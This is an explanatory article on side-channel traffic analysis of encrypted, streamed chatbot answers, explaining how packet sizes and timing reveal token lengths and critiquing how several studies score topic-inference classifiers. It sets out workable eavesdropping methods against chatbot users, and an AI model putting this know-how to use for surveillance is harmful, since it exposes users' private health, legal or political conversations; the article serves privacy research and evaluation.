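# Measuring how well an eavesdropper can tell the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation

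## What a network observer sees and how an experiment turns it into a score

Traffic analysis is a way to learn about encrypted communication without breaking the encryption, using what remains visible, which is the size, timing and direction of each message. Researchers have long used it to guess which website a person is visiting, and in 2024 they began to publish such attacks on chatbots. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its answer in short pieces of text called tokens and usually sends each one to the user as soon as it is generated. An answer therefore crosses the network as a long sequence of small encrypted packets, and this sequence differs from one answer to the next. Researchers run experiments to measure how well someone can infer a conversation's topic from the sequence, and the percentages they report depend a good deal on how they set up the measurement.

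Most of the evidence comes from six studies, which do not all measure the same thing. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to reconstruct the wording of answers from the lengths of their tokens. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used only packet arrival times. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) used both packet sizes and timing to try to infer private attributes of people using medical and financial applications. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover both the user's question and the chatbot's reply, with a topic classifier as the first stage. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried only to distinguish conversations on one chosen subject from all others, a narrower task that is closer to what a censor might want. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in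 *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, built a public collection of traffic on which other researchers can compare their methods.

### Tokens, streaming and the size of a packet

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the space before a word usually belongs to that word's token. The language model behind a chatbot computes tokens in order, because each one depends on all those before it. A long answer can take many seconds, so most services stream it, sending tokens while the model is still computing the rest. The user's question normally travels in one piece, so most of the structure a network observer can see is in the answer.

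Between the service and the user's device, everything travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web browsing. TLS keeps an eavesdropper from reading the text or changing it unnoticed. It was never a promise to hide how much text there is. McDonald and Bar Or put the relation in one line:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The plaintext is the message before encryption, the ciphertext is the encrypted message that crosses the network, and C is a small constant, such as the length of the authentication code that lets the receiver detect tampering. An older standards document in The RFC Archive gives 16 bytes as the typical increase in length.

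How closely the size of an encrypted message matches the length of its text depends on the cipher. Some ciphers work in fixed blocks, often of 16 bytes, and round every message up to a whole number of blocks. A stream cipher combines the text with a secret sequence byte by byte, so the output is exactly as long as the input. The current TLS standard, the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, requires applications to support AES-GCM, which turns a block cipher into a stream cipher, and recommends ChaCha20, which is already a stream cipher. Compressing the text before encryption would make its length harder to infer, but Weiss and colleagues found that most of the chatbot vendors they examined neither compressed nor padded their traffic at the time.

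Suppose a chatbot's whole answer is "I have an itchy rash", a sentence Weiss and colleagues use to explain tokens. It has five tokens, and each English letter or space takes up one byte. Suppose also that the service adds 102 bytes of fixed material to every token, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for DeepSeek's web chatbot.

| Token, with the space before it | Characters | Packet on the network |
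|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 103 bytes |
| have | 5 | 107 bytes |
| an | 3 | 105 bytes |
| itchy | 6 | 108 bytes |
| rash | 5 | 107 bytes |

An observer who knows the constant subtracts it and is left with 1, 5, 3, 6, 5. One who does not know it loses little, since the differences between packets are the same either way. (A cipher that rounded each of these messages up to a multiple of 16 bytes would have made all five 112 bytes long, and the leak would vanish in this example.)

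Recovering the words from 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 is much harder, because different words can have the same length, as "have" and "rash" do here. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. They count at least 880 candidates for the first and 905 for the second, which gives close to 800,000 grammatical sentences from two unknown words. They therefore trained a language model to propose likely sentences for a given sequence of lengths. An eavesdropper who only wants the topic doesn't need to recover the words. Answers on different subjects tend to differ in vocabulary, layout and length, and a topic classifier can work if these differences change the sequence of sizes often and consistently enough.

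Real services vary more than the table shows. Some send the whole answer so far with every new token, so the observer takes the difference in size between successive packets. Others put several tokens in one packet. In DeepSeek's API, Zhang and colleagues observed an 804-byte packet and interpreted it as three tokens, each with 264 bytes of fixed material. That leaves 12 characters for the three tokens combined, and the observer can't tell how many belong to each.

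TLS 1.3 permits extra padding, and software libraries such as GnuTLS let an application choose how much to add to a message. The standard does not specify when or how much to pad. Adding a fixed amount does not hide token lengths, because it only makes C larger. Jeliński (2022) noticed in *TLS1.3 record padding* that Java's implementation was doing this, adding exactly 16 zeros to every record. Several chatbot providers have since introduced padding of random length, which disturbs the relation between packet size and token length.

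Timing is a second source of information, and it would remain even if every packet had the same size. Many services speed up their models with shortcuts whose benefit depends on the text. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and drafting resumes from there. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts, and difficult text arrives more slowly. Carlini and Nasr give the example of the token after "1 + 2 =", which is easier to predict than the one after "log(53.5) =". When a service sends all the accepted tokens in a single packet, packet sizes also depend on how predictable the text is. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) exploits these sizes on the grounds that, unlike times, they do not vary with server or network load.

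A trace is the recorded sequence of packets for one turn of a conversation. Pouryousef and colleagues write it as a list of triples (t, s, d), one for each packet, where t is the time since the start of the trace, s is the packet's size, and d is its direction, to or from the user. The rest of the experiment uses only this list.

### Who the observer is, and what the experiments grant them

All six studies consider a passive observer, who can record encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt or change it. (Carlini and Nasr also examine a stronger attacker, who controls part of the prompt.) The observer needs a place on the path between the user and the service. An internet provider already has one, and a government may obtain access through the provider. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the work by McDonald and Bar Or, adds someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. A compromised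 router further along the path would also work. The observer does not need to break into the user's device or the chatbot company's servers.

The observer must also know what traffic on a given topic looks like, so the studies make a second assumption, that the observer can use the same service as the person under observation. Weiss and colleagues suppose that the observer can register as a free or paying user. The observer then asks questions of known content, records the resulting traffic, and trains a classifier on these labelled traces. This assumption is reasonable for a public chatbot, but a specialised application requires an insider or a customer, such as the curious co-worker in Zhang and colleagues' example, who uses the same tool. Carlini and Nasr let the observer send as many queries as the budget allows, but give no access to the model's inner workings.

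*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised AI software on their own computers, considers traffic analysis for that purpose. It notes that the method requires a capture point on the network path and separately trained models for each provider, and that the result is only a probability.

Some experiments also make smaller assumptions that favor the observer. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer can identify which language model is in use. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can correctly split a continuous recording into single interactions. They could do this in their own experiment because their software had logged when each interaction began and ended, but an internet provider watching a household would have to infer the boundaries from the traffic.

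### From a list of prompts to a flagged trace

The experiments follow roughly the same order, starting with the prompts. In *Whisper Leak*, for example, McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic, the subject the observer wants to detect, and had a language model write 100 phrasings of a question about it. For comparison traffic, which the classifier must not flag, they drew 11,716 unrelated questions from a public Quora dataset.

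McDonald and Bar Or then sent each chatbot model each target phrasing 100 times and each comparison question once, for up to 21,716 queries per model. Repeating a phrasing is useful because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question gets a different answer, and a different trace, each time. They set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 1.0 to encourage variety.

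The researchers took two precautions at this stage to guard against differences between traces that had nothing to do with topic. Providers sometimes store work from earlier queries and reuse it when the same text comes in again, which speeds up the reply, so the researchers inserted extra spaces at random places to make every query unique. They also shuffled the target and comparison questions together. If they had sent all the money-laundering questions first, a temporary slowdown at the provider could have made those traces distinguishable regardless of their topic.

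While the answers streamed in, a packet-capture program recorded the traffic at the researchers' end of the connection. From each recording, the researchers kept the sizes of the encrypted records and the intervals between them. These studies use the researchers' own traffic rather than that of real users because researchers who send the questions themselves know the correct label for every recording.

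The experimenter next extracts features from each trace, the numbers that the classifier will receive, and this choice limits what the classifier can learn. Traces vary in length, and many classifiers need an input of fixed length. For two of their three classifiers, McDonald and Bar Or picked a length that 95% of a model's traces did not exceed and padded shorter traces with zeros, so the classifier still received the sequence packet by packet. Pouryousef and colleagues instead computed 176 summary statistics for each trace, then dropped those that never varied, which left 168. Many of these describe bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. Carlini and Nasr used only the intervals between packets, and they requested just 150 tokens of output for each query so that the length of the answer could not reveal the prompt.

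Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. The studies use several kinds of classifier, from a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to neural networks of the kind used to process text. When there is one target topic, the classifier typically gives each trace a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it resembles the target class. The experimenter sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every trace that scores above it.

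The last step is to score the classifier on traces it was not trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise its training traces, so high accuracy on those is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. McDonald and Bar Or set aside 20 of the 100 target phrasings, called held-out prompts, and used all their repetitions purely for testing. Pouryousef and colleagues held out 12 of their 60 prompts at a time, rotating until every prompt had been used for testing. Zhang and colleagues split their traces 8:1:1 into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set. An "unseen" trace can therefore come from a new question or be a new recording of a question used in training, which is an easier test.

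### What the scores measure

Suppose the test set holds 100 traces on the target topic and 1,000 comparison traces. At some threshold, the classifier flags 90 of the target traces and 10 of the comparison traces.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target traces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Comparison traces | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

These counts yield all the common scores except one.

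| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of target traces that the classifier flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False positive rate | share of comparison traces that it wrongly flags | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged traces that really are on the target topic | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Accuracy | share of all traces that it labels correctly | (90 + 990) / 1,100 | 98.2% |
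| Balanced accuracy | recall averaged over both classes | (90% + 99%) / 2 | 94.5% |

Recall and precision are equal here by coincidence, because there are 100 target traces (the denominator for recall) and 100 flagged traces (the denominator for precision). Someone who has asked about the target topic wants to know the recall, which is the chance that the observer catches the conversation. Someone who has never asked about it has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The observer needs the precision to decide what to do about a flag.

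Accuracy is the most familiar of the five and the least informative in this setting. Of the 1,080 correct decisions, 990 concern comparison traces, simply because there are so many of them. A classifier that never flagged anything would be useless to an observer and would still reach 90.9%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the recall of each class separately and then taking the mean, so the 100 target traces weigh as much as the 1,000 others. The definition extends to any number of classes. Pouryousef and colleagues give it for C classes as

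BA = (1/C) × Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

where TPᵢ is the number of traces of class i that the classifier labels correctly, and FNᵢ the number that it assigns to some other class.

The remaining score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), does not depend on choosing a single threshold, as the five values above do. A stricter threshold might flag 60 target traces and no comparison traces, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 100%. A looser one might flag all 100 target traces and 300 comparison traces, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the AUPRC is the area under it. If straight lines join these two points and the one from the threshold used above, and precision is 100% for any recall below 60%, the area is about 0.94, or 94%. An AUPRC of 100% means that every target trace scored higher than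 every comparison trace, so some threshold would separate the two groups without error.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the AUPRC because it emphasizes precision, which matters when target conversations are scarce. But the AUPRC averages over all thresholds, so it can obscure performance in the part of the curve an observer would use. An observer who can follow up only a few flagged conversations needs a strict threshold, where recall is low and precision must be very high. Two classifiers with the same AUPRC may perform quite differently there.

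So a paper could correctly report 98.2%, 94.5%, 94% or 90% for the same classifier, depending on the measure used. Pouryousef and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, McDonald and Bar Or report AUPRC, and Zhang and colleagues report plain accuracy for their topic classifier. A higher percentage in one paper than in another is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a stronger attack.

Some scores also depend more than others on the make-up of the test set. If the researchers had collected ten times as many comparison traces of the same kind, recall, the false positive rate and balanced accuracy would stay about the same at a given threshold, because they are calculated from each class separately. Precision would fall, because there would be about ten times as many false alarms but still only 90 correct ones. The AUPRC would also fall, unless the classifier had separated the two groups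 perfectly.

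## What counts as a topic, and compared with what

A classifier's score also depends on how broad the topic is and which other conversations it is compared with. A topic can be as broad as financial crime or as narrow as a single question, and a classifier that recognises the question may fail on the broader subject. Conversations about money laundering are easier to distinguish from conversations about rainbows than from conversations about tax fraud.

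The studies differ widely in what they try to infer. For McDonald and Bar Or, the topic is close to a single question. For Zhang and colleagues, it is one label from a fixed list, such as a disease. Weiss and colleagues use no list and count a topic as inferred when their reconstructed text is similar enough to the original. Pouryousef and colleagues infer a "prompt category", which is a kind of task, such as summarising a text or writing code, whatever the subject.

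Soleimani and colleagues infer private attributes in medical and financial applications. They report 71 to 92% accuracy on a service built with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and 50 to 90% on ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues summarise this work as recovering about 70% of conversation topics, but two people can discuss the same topic and have different private attributes. The percentages also mean little without the number of possible answers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy when an attribute has two equally common values, but 50% would be a strong result if it had ten.

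### One question about money laundering

McDonald and Bar Or print all 100 of their target questions. About two-thirds ask only whether money laundering is illegal, in wordings that range from "Is money laundering unlawful?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?" Roughly a quarter ask something more specific, such as what the federal penalties are, whether there is a duty to report suspicions, or how the rules differ between countries. Seven don't use the word "laundering" and ask, for instance, about cleaning dirty money.

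The varied wording of these questions makes the test look harder than it is, because the classifier works from the chatbot's answers. A chatbot will probably answer most of the questions similarly, by confirming that money laundering is illegal, explaining what it is and describing the penalties.

The comparison questions are a random sample from Quora. The printed examples include questions about where most rainbows occur, how to tell love from infatuation, how plant cells divide without centrioles, and which coding bootcamps are best. One is about the merits and drawbacks of a system for appointing supreme court judges, which touches on law, but its answer would look quite different from a confirmation that something is a crime. So the two groups differ in the kind of question as well as the subject.

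| | Legal question | Other kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| About money laundering | nearly all the target questions | almost none |
| About something else | probably a small share of the comparison questions | most of the comparison questions |

A classifier could do well on this test by recognising answers about money laundering, but it might do nearly as well by recognising short legal answers that begin with "yes". Readers cannot tell which it does from the AUPRC scores, which are often above 98%. Finding out would require many more conversations from the two nearly empty cells of the table.

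McDonald and Bar Or say they have not tried a wider set of related target questions, and suggest that doing so might improve their results. More varied training examples could well help, but answers to a wider set of questions have less in common, which makes them harder to recognise, so the net effect could go either way.

### Ten diseases and ten kinds of contract clause

Zhang and colleagues wanted finer distinctions than those in some earlier work, which they describe as telling English from French or mathematics from general questions. They used DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic medical records, and LEDGAR, a dataset of clauses from contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator. From each they took ten labels (diseases in DDXPlus, clause types in LEDGAR) and built about 10,000 prompts.

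They sent these prompts to six deployments and collected about 10,000 traces from each DeepSeek service and about 5,000 from each of the others. The 8:1:1 split leaves roughly 1,000 test traces for each DeepSeek service and 500 for each of the others. They extracted from each trace the number of tokens that arrived together and, in the fuller version, the average number of characters per token. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test traces for which the classifier ranked the correct label first.

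| Deployment | Medical, full features | Legal, full features | Medical, token counts only | Legal, token counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek web chatbot | 98.2 | 92.9 | 73.3 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek API | 93.7 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o API | 73.0 | 80.7 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Chatbot built on GPT | 92.0 | 89.2 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| vLLM chatbot | 91.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 | 64.9 |
| vLLM API | 87.4 | 85.6 | 76.5 | 60.9 |

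With the full features, accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 98.2%. Against the two GPT deployments, token counts alone were about as accurate as guessing among ten equally common labels.

The medical figures in effect measure how well the classifier can identify which disease the chatbot chose from a list, which is a narrower task than recognising a conversation about a disease. Each prompt describes a patient's symptoms and asks which disease on the list fits them best. The answer has to name one of those diseases and will usually explain why the symptoms fit, so the disease label largely determines the wording. People who already know they have the disease might ask whether they can still fly, how to tell their family, or what the tablets cost, and the answers to those questions would have little wording in common.

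Some medical software works this way, taking in a questionnaire and returning a preliminary diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of application as their illustration. The figures are relevant to its users, but they are much weaker evidence about people who type health questions into a general chatbot.

The legal prompts vary more than the medical prompts because each contains a different contract clause, and accuracy is lower for the legal prompts in five of the six deployments. This is consistent with uniform prompts making the task easier, but the two domains also differ in other ways.

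Zhang and colleagues also tried 100 types of clause on the two GPT deployments. Accuracy was 92% for the chatbot and 80% for the API, much the same as with ten types. More labels normally make classification harder, but the researchers also had far more data, about 80,000 samples. The data was very uneven, with about six clauses labelled "Books" for every 1,000 on governing law. Plain accuracy gives most weight to the common types, so it could stay high even if the classifier failed on most of the rare ones.

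### Similar text as evidence of a topic

Weiss and colleagues reconstruct sentences, so they need a rule for when an inexact reconstruction still gives the topic away. They use a language model to turn the original and the reconstruction into two lists of numbers, or vectors, a and b, which tend to be close when the texts have similar meanings. They then compute the cosine similarity

φ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

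which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and can fall as low as −1. If φ is above 0.5, they count the topic as inferred.

In the version published at the USENIX Security conference, 52.7% of reconstructions pass this threshold, and 27% exceed 0.9, the researchers' cutoff for accurate reconstruction. An earlier preprint gives 54.5% and 28.9%. These figures apply to the first segment of each response, roughly its opening sentence, although both abstracts present them, rounded, as shares of an assistant's responses. For whole responses, the success rate is 38% in both versions. For prompts on subjects outside the training data, the first-segment rate fell to 28%.

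For the conference version, the researchers improved the test by removing test prompts that closely matched a training prompt and by checking the threshold with a survey. They showed 100 people 50 pairs of sentences, each an original and its reconstruction, and most participants thought the topic had leaked when φ was above about 0.5. However, the question was worded generously, asking whether the content or topic of the original was revealed "in any way".

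The researchers' own examples show how much this allows. One original sentence was "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function." The reconstruction replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns", scored 0.66 and counted as a success. It would be a success for an observer interested in alcohol, but it would mislead an insurer looking for people with liver disease. In another success, with a score of 0.53, a sentence about foods that help with mental focus and productivity became one about weight loss and inflammation.

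A more basic problem is that calculating the similarity score requires the original text, which the researchers have but an observer does not. The observer sees only the reconstruction, which can be fluent but completely wrong. In one of the failures, a sentence about cider in Normandy was reconstructed as one about coral bleaching. An observer looking for conversations about coral would have flagged it. The success rate does not count such false alarms, so it cannot be compared with the recall and false positive rate of a topic classifier. To get comparable figures, the researchers would have to choose a target topic, decide from each reconstruction alone whether to flag it, and only then check the originals.

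Zhang and colleagues adopt the 50% threshold for a different task. They apply it to the average similarity of the recovered prompt and the recovered response, and by this rule they succeed in about 95% of cases. Their method first retrieves stored conversations whose traces resemble the target's, and these conversations are already very similar to the target conversation.

| Mean cosine similarity to the original | Medical | Legal |
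|---|---|---|
| Retrieved responses | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| Retrieved prompts | 0.943 | 0.470 |
| Average of the two | 0.90 | 0.66 |

A typical retrieved example would therefore pass the threshold before any reconstruction. The researchers also gave the actual prompts to a second language model, whose answers scored 0.860 and 0.869. By this measure, a stored answer to another patient's question was about as close to the original as a different model's answer to the same question. A threshold of 0.5 is far too low to separate good reconstructions from bad ones when the texts are this similar.

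The retrieval step uses the trace, so its high scores may partly reflect the leak. But there is no comparison with the similarity score of an example picked at random from the same application. With ten diseases and one prompt format, that score might also exceed 0.5.

Character-level similarity, a stricter measure, can rise considerably with reconstruction. For medical responses from the GPT-based chatbot, it rose from 0.32 for the retrieved examples to 0.85 after reconstruction. For the vLLM API, it barely rose, to 0.33, although the researchers still counted 78.6% of those attacks as successful.

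### Conversations near the edge of a topic

A person can judge whether a conversation is about money laundering without being told exactly where the topic ends, but a classifier learns the topic only from its training examples. To find out what it detects, researchers have to test it on conversations that share some features of the target and lack others. A detector trained on McDonald and Bar Or's questions could be tested this way.

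A detector should flag a question about whether tax fraud is illegal if the topic is financial crime generally, but not if it is money laundering. The answer will probably have the same shape as answers about money laundering, with a confirmation, a definition and some penalties. The detector might still be able to tell them apart by the lengths of their key phrases, which would recur throughout the answers. If each word is a single token, "money laundering" appears as lengths of 6 and 11 characters, counting the spaces, and "tax fraud" as 4 and 6. "False accounting", an offence in English law, is a harder test because it also gives 6 and 11. If the detector flagged tax fraud as often as money laundering, it would be responding to the form of the answer. If it passed that test but flagged false accounting, it would probably be relying on the lengths of the key phrase.

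Suppose a novelist asks for help with a chapter about a man who launders money through a car wash. The conversation is about money laundering, but the answer will contain scenes and dialogue and perhaps no law. A detector trained on legal answers would probably miss it. Whether that is an error depends on the observer, since a financial investigator would not want the novel flagged and a censor might especially want it flagged. The data used by Weiss and colleagues would not settle the question, because they trained and tested only on the general inquiries in their source dataset and left out the creative writing.

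A target question translated into another language should still count as on topic. But all 100 target questions are in English, and Weiss and colleagues explicitly assume English text. Translation changes the words and how the model divides them into tokens. It can also change the number of bytes per letter, since in UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. Output length changes too, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the number of output tokens to infer the target language of a translation. A detector trained on English may therefore miss the same question in Russian. Adding Russian target questions to the training set would not be enough if the comparison questions were all in English, because the detector could learn to recognise Russian instead of the topic.

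The last case is a long chat about starting a business, in which the user asks once whether some arrangement would count as money laundering. The researchers have to decide whether to label each turn or the whole conversation. If the detector judges each turn separately and the observer flags any conversation with at least one flagged turn, false alarms accumulate. With a false positive rate of 1% per turn and independent errors, an innocent conversation of 40 turns has a 33% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the detector judges the conversation as a whole, it may miss the one relevant answer among the other 39.

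McDonald and Bar Or did not test multi-turn conversations but expect them to leak more, because patterns accumulate. This is plausible when someone keeps returning to a subject. It is less plausible for a single passing question. The answer may be brief, and it may never name the topic because the earlier turns have already made it clear.

### Why easy comparison questions raise the score

Suppose a detector flags 90% of target conversations, 0.1% of unrelated questions and 40% of near misses, which are questions about the legality of some other financial crime. These invented rates show how much the choice of comparison questions can matter. Each test below has 100 target traces and 1,000 comparison traces.

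| Near misses among the comparison traces | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.14% | 98% |
| 500 in 1,000 | 200.5 | 20% | 31% |

Both rows use the same detector. A random sample of Quora questions is likely to be much closer to the first row, and even with more than 11,000 questions it may contain too few near misses to measure how often the detector flags them.

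Topics from distant subjects seem easy to tell apart. When Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier on the medical and legal labels together, which doubled the number of labels, the classification error rose by only 0.5%. Their main test is harder than McDonald and Bar Or's in that the classifier must distinguish each disease from nine others whose answers have the same format. It is easier in that every test trace belongs to one of the ten labels, so the classifier never has to reject anything unfamiliar.

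A random sample of comparison questions is the right choice for estimating the average false positive rate over all users, if Quora resembles what people ask chatbots, because near misses are rare in ordinary traffic too. But the average doesn't show which users receive the false alarms. Accountants, law students and bank compliance staff often ask about financial crime, and for them the relevant figure would be closer to 40% than to 0.14%. A study can cover both cases by keeping the random sample and reporting the false positive rate on near misses separately.

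Another defence, which is correct, is that a narrow target and easy comparison questions are enough to prove that a leak exists. If the encrypted traffic revealed nothing about the content, no classifier could separate any two groups of conversations better than chance, so one successful separation proves that it reveals something. This holds whether the classifier recognised money laundering or only the form of a legal answer, since both are facts about the content.

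In a standard cryptographic definition of secure encryption, an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and must be unable to tell which it is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The attacker can choose the pair that is easiest to tell apart. The two messages must normally have the same length, because ordinary encryption does not hide length, so the definition excludes much of what streamed answers leak. Soleimani and colleagues developed an indistinguishability framework for chatbot services and used it to show that real services that stream their answers are insecure.

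A narrow target can also be realistic. A government might care about one banned book or one planned demonstration, and it could write its own list of likely questions. But McDonald and Bar Or conclude that observers could identify, with few false positives, people who discuss political dissent, healthcare or legal matters. These topics are broader, and people discuss them in their own words and for many different reasons. Testing that claim would require target prompts from many people and comparison prompts from people with related interests.

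## Classifier design and the separation of training from test data

Two research groups could choose the same target topic and comparison questions and still report different scores if they used different classifiers or held back different traces for testing. McDonald and Bar Or tried three kinds of classifier on traffic from each of 28 chatbot models, training each kind on packet sizes, the times between packets, or both. They ran each of these nine configurations five times with different random splits of the data, training 1,260 classifiers in all. An observer would need fewer, but probably a separate one for each chatbot model, because the models behave so differently, as Bar Or explained on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast.

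### How the three classifiers represent a trace

In the earlier example, the sentence "I have an itchy rash" produced packets of 103, 107, 105, 108 and 107 bytes. Each of the three classifiers would receive these sizes in a different form.

The simplest is LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its input must be a list of fixed length, so the example becomes 103, 107, 105, 108, 107, 0, 0, 0 and so on, followed by the times between packets, also padded with zeros. LightGBM treats each position in this list as a separate feature. A tree can test whether the fourth packet is larger than 106 bytes, but it has no built-in representation of packet order. If an answer opens with one extra word, all the later sizes shift by one position, and a rule about the fourth packet now applies to a different word. LightGBM should therefore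 do best when answers on the target topic open in similar ways.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the packets in order and keeps a running memory of what it has read. McDonald and Bar Or used a bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the sequence backwards, so that its output for each packet reflects the packets on both sides. The network first turns each size and each time into 32 numbers, whose values it learns during training. For packet i it then produces a vector hᵢ, and an attention mechanism assigns that vector a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The final decision depends on the weighted average

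c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

The classifier can give an informative packet a large weight wherever it occurs, so the packet lengths produced by "money laundering" can count as evidence even if the phrase appears in a different place in each answer.

The third classifier adapts DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of English text. DistilBERT accepts only tokens, so the researchers sorted the packet sizes into 50 bins with roughly equal numbers of packets in each, did the same with the times, and added one token to the vocabulary for each bin. The classifier cannot distinguish between two sizes in the same bin. When it uses both kinds of data, it takes up to 255 sizes followed by up to 255 times and ignores the rest of a long answer.

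McDonald said on the podcast that the classifier did not rely only on the length of an answer, which the zeros in the padded sequences reveal. When Bar Or ran a trained classifier live, updating its prediction with each new token, it identified the topic as money laundering while the answer was still arriving. The paper does not measure this, but the demonstration shows that the length of the whole answer was not the only signal.

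### The scores for 28 models

The main results table gives the median AUPRC over five trials for each configuration. In the excerpt below, the first three columns are all for the LSTM and differ only in the data it received. The last column gives the highest score from any of the nine configurations.

| Chatbot model and host | Sizes only | Times only | Both | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
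| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 64.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.3 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Lambda) | 97.8 | 68.3 | 76.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Groq) | 70.0 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.3 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

Of the 28 models, Mistral Large has the highest best score, Llama 3.1 8B the 14th highest, and Nova Lite the lowest.

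According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models exceed 98%. The printed table has 12 above 98%, one at exactly 98.0%, and 17 above 97%, so the text probably gives the wrong threshold. The table's "Average" row has a similar error, which the text repeats in reporting that the LSTM averages 97.1% on packet sizes. The 28 printed scores in that column have a mean of about 89% and a median close to 97%. The median does not reflect the LSTM's low scores for 12 of the models, which were only between 70% and 83%.

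Packet sizes carry nearly all the usable information for the most exposed models. For each of the top 17, the best classifier that used only sizes came within 0.3 points of the best score overall, while the best that used only times reached 60% to 79%. Timing matters more where a service sends several tokens together. The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six at a time. For that model, the LSTM scored about 80% with either sizes or times alone and 91.2% with both.

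The host can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's service and 93.4% on Microsoft's, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% and 89.7%. Both services sent about one token at a time, so batching does not explain the difference. Each score in this table applies only to one model on one service at the time of the recordings.

A low score from one classifier is weak evidence that a service leaks little. Adding times to sizes cut the LSTM's score for Llama 3.1 8B from 97.8% to 76.3%, although a classifier can in principle ignore data that does not help it. For Llama 4 Scout, the LSTM scored 70.0% on sizes, while DistilBERT scored 97.3%. Gaps this large probably mean that training went badly for the lower-scoring configuration.

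It is also unclear how much DistilBERT gains from its pretraining on English text, since the new tokens for sizes and times were not part of that pretraining. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested the benefit of pretraining in models that classify encrypted traffic. They froze the pretrained part and trained only a small classifier on top of it. On a task with 120 websites, five earlier models scored between 2% and 30%, and a simple classifier with no pretraining did better than all of them. McDonald and Bar Or also tested a simpler classifier, LightGBM, which gave the best result for five of their 28 language models, compared with 15 for the LSTM and eight for DistilBERT.

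### Choosing the best of nine by its test score

The "best" column is biased upwards because the highest of several noisy measurements usually includes a positive random error. If nine configurations all had a true score of 97%, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the nine would average about 98.5%. The real bias is likely to be smaller because the nine configurations learn from the same recordings, so their errors are partly correlated. Estimating the bias would require the spread between trials, which the paper does not report.

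One way to see how much the selection could matter is to stay with a single configuration for all 28 models. The LSTM with sizes alone puts 11 models above 98%, only one fewer than the best of nine. DistilBERT with both kinds of data puts eight above that mark, and LightGBM with both puts two. So the headline changes little for someone who would have picked the LSTM in advance, and a great deal for someone who would have picked LightGBM. (Settling on the LSTM after seeing the table is itself a mild form of selection.)

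An observer could also try nine configurations, but would have to choose one before watching anyone, so the score that matters is the chosen classifier's score on new traffic. The researchers could reproduce this with a separate selection set. They could train all nine configurations on 60 of the 100 phrasings, compare them on another 20, and test only the best one on the last 20, dividing the comparison questions in the same way. Any luck that helped the chosen classifier on the second group would not carry over to the third, so its final score would be free of this bias.

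The existing validation set was not suited to the job because it drew on the same phrasings as the training set. McDonald and Bar Or took the recordings of the 80 training phrasings, 8,000 per model, and set aside 5% at random for validation. On average, that put five recordings of each phrasing in the validation set and left 95 in the training set. A classifier that had memorised the answers to those 80 questions would score very well on this validation set but might do worse on new questions. The researchers used the set to decide when to stop training, so training may have continued past the point at which the classifier was best at unfamiliar phrasings. This would tend to lower the test scores, making it one of the few flaws that make the attack look weaker.

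### Two thousand recordings of twenty questions

McDonald said on the podcast that he and Bar Or held out whole phrasings for the test because they did not want to reward a classifier for overfitting to one question. This ensured that no classifier had seen a test phrasing before, but it also means that each test's 2,000 target recordings come from only 20 questions.

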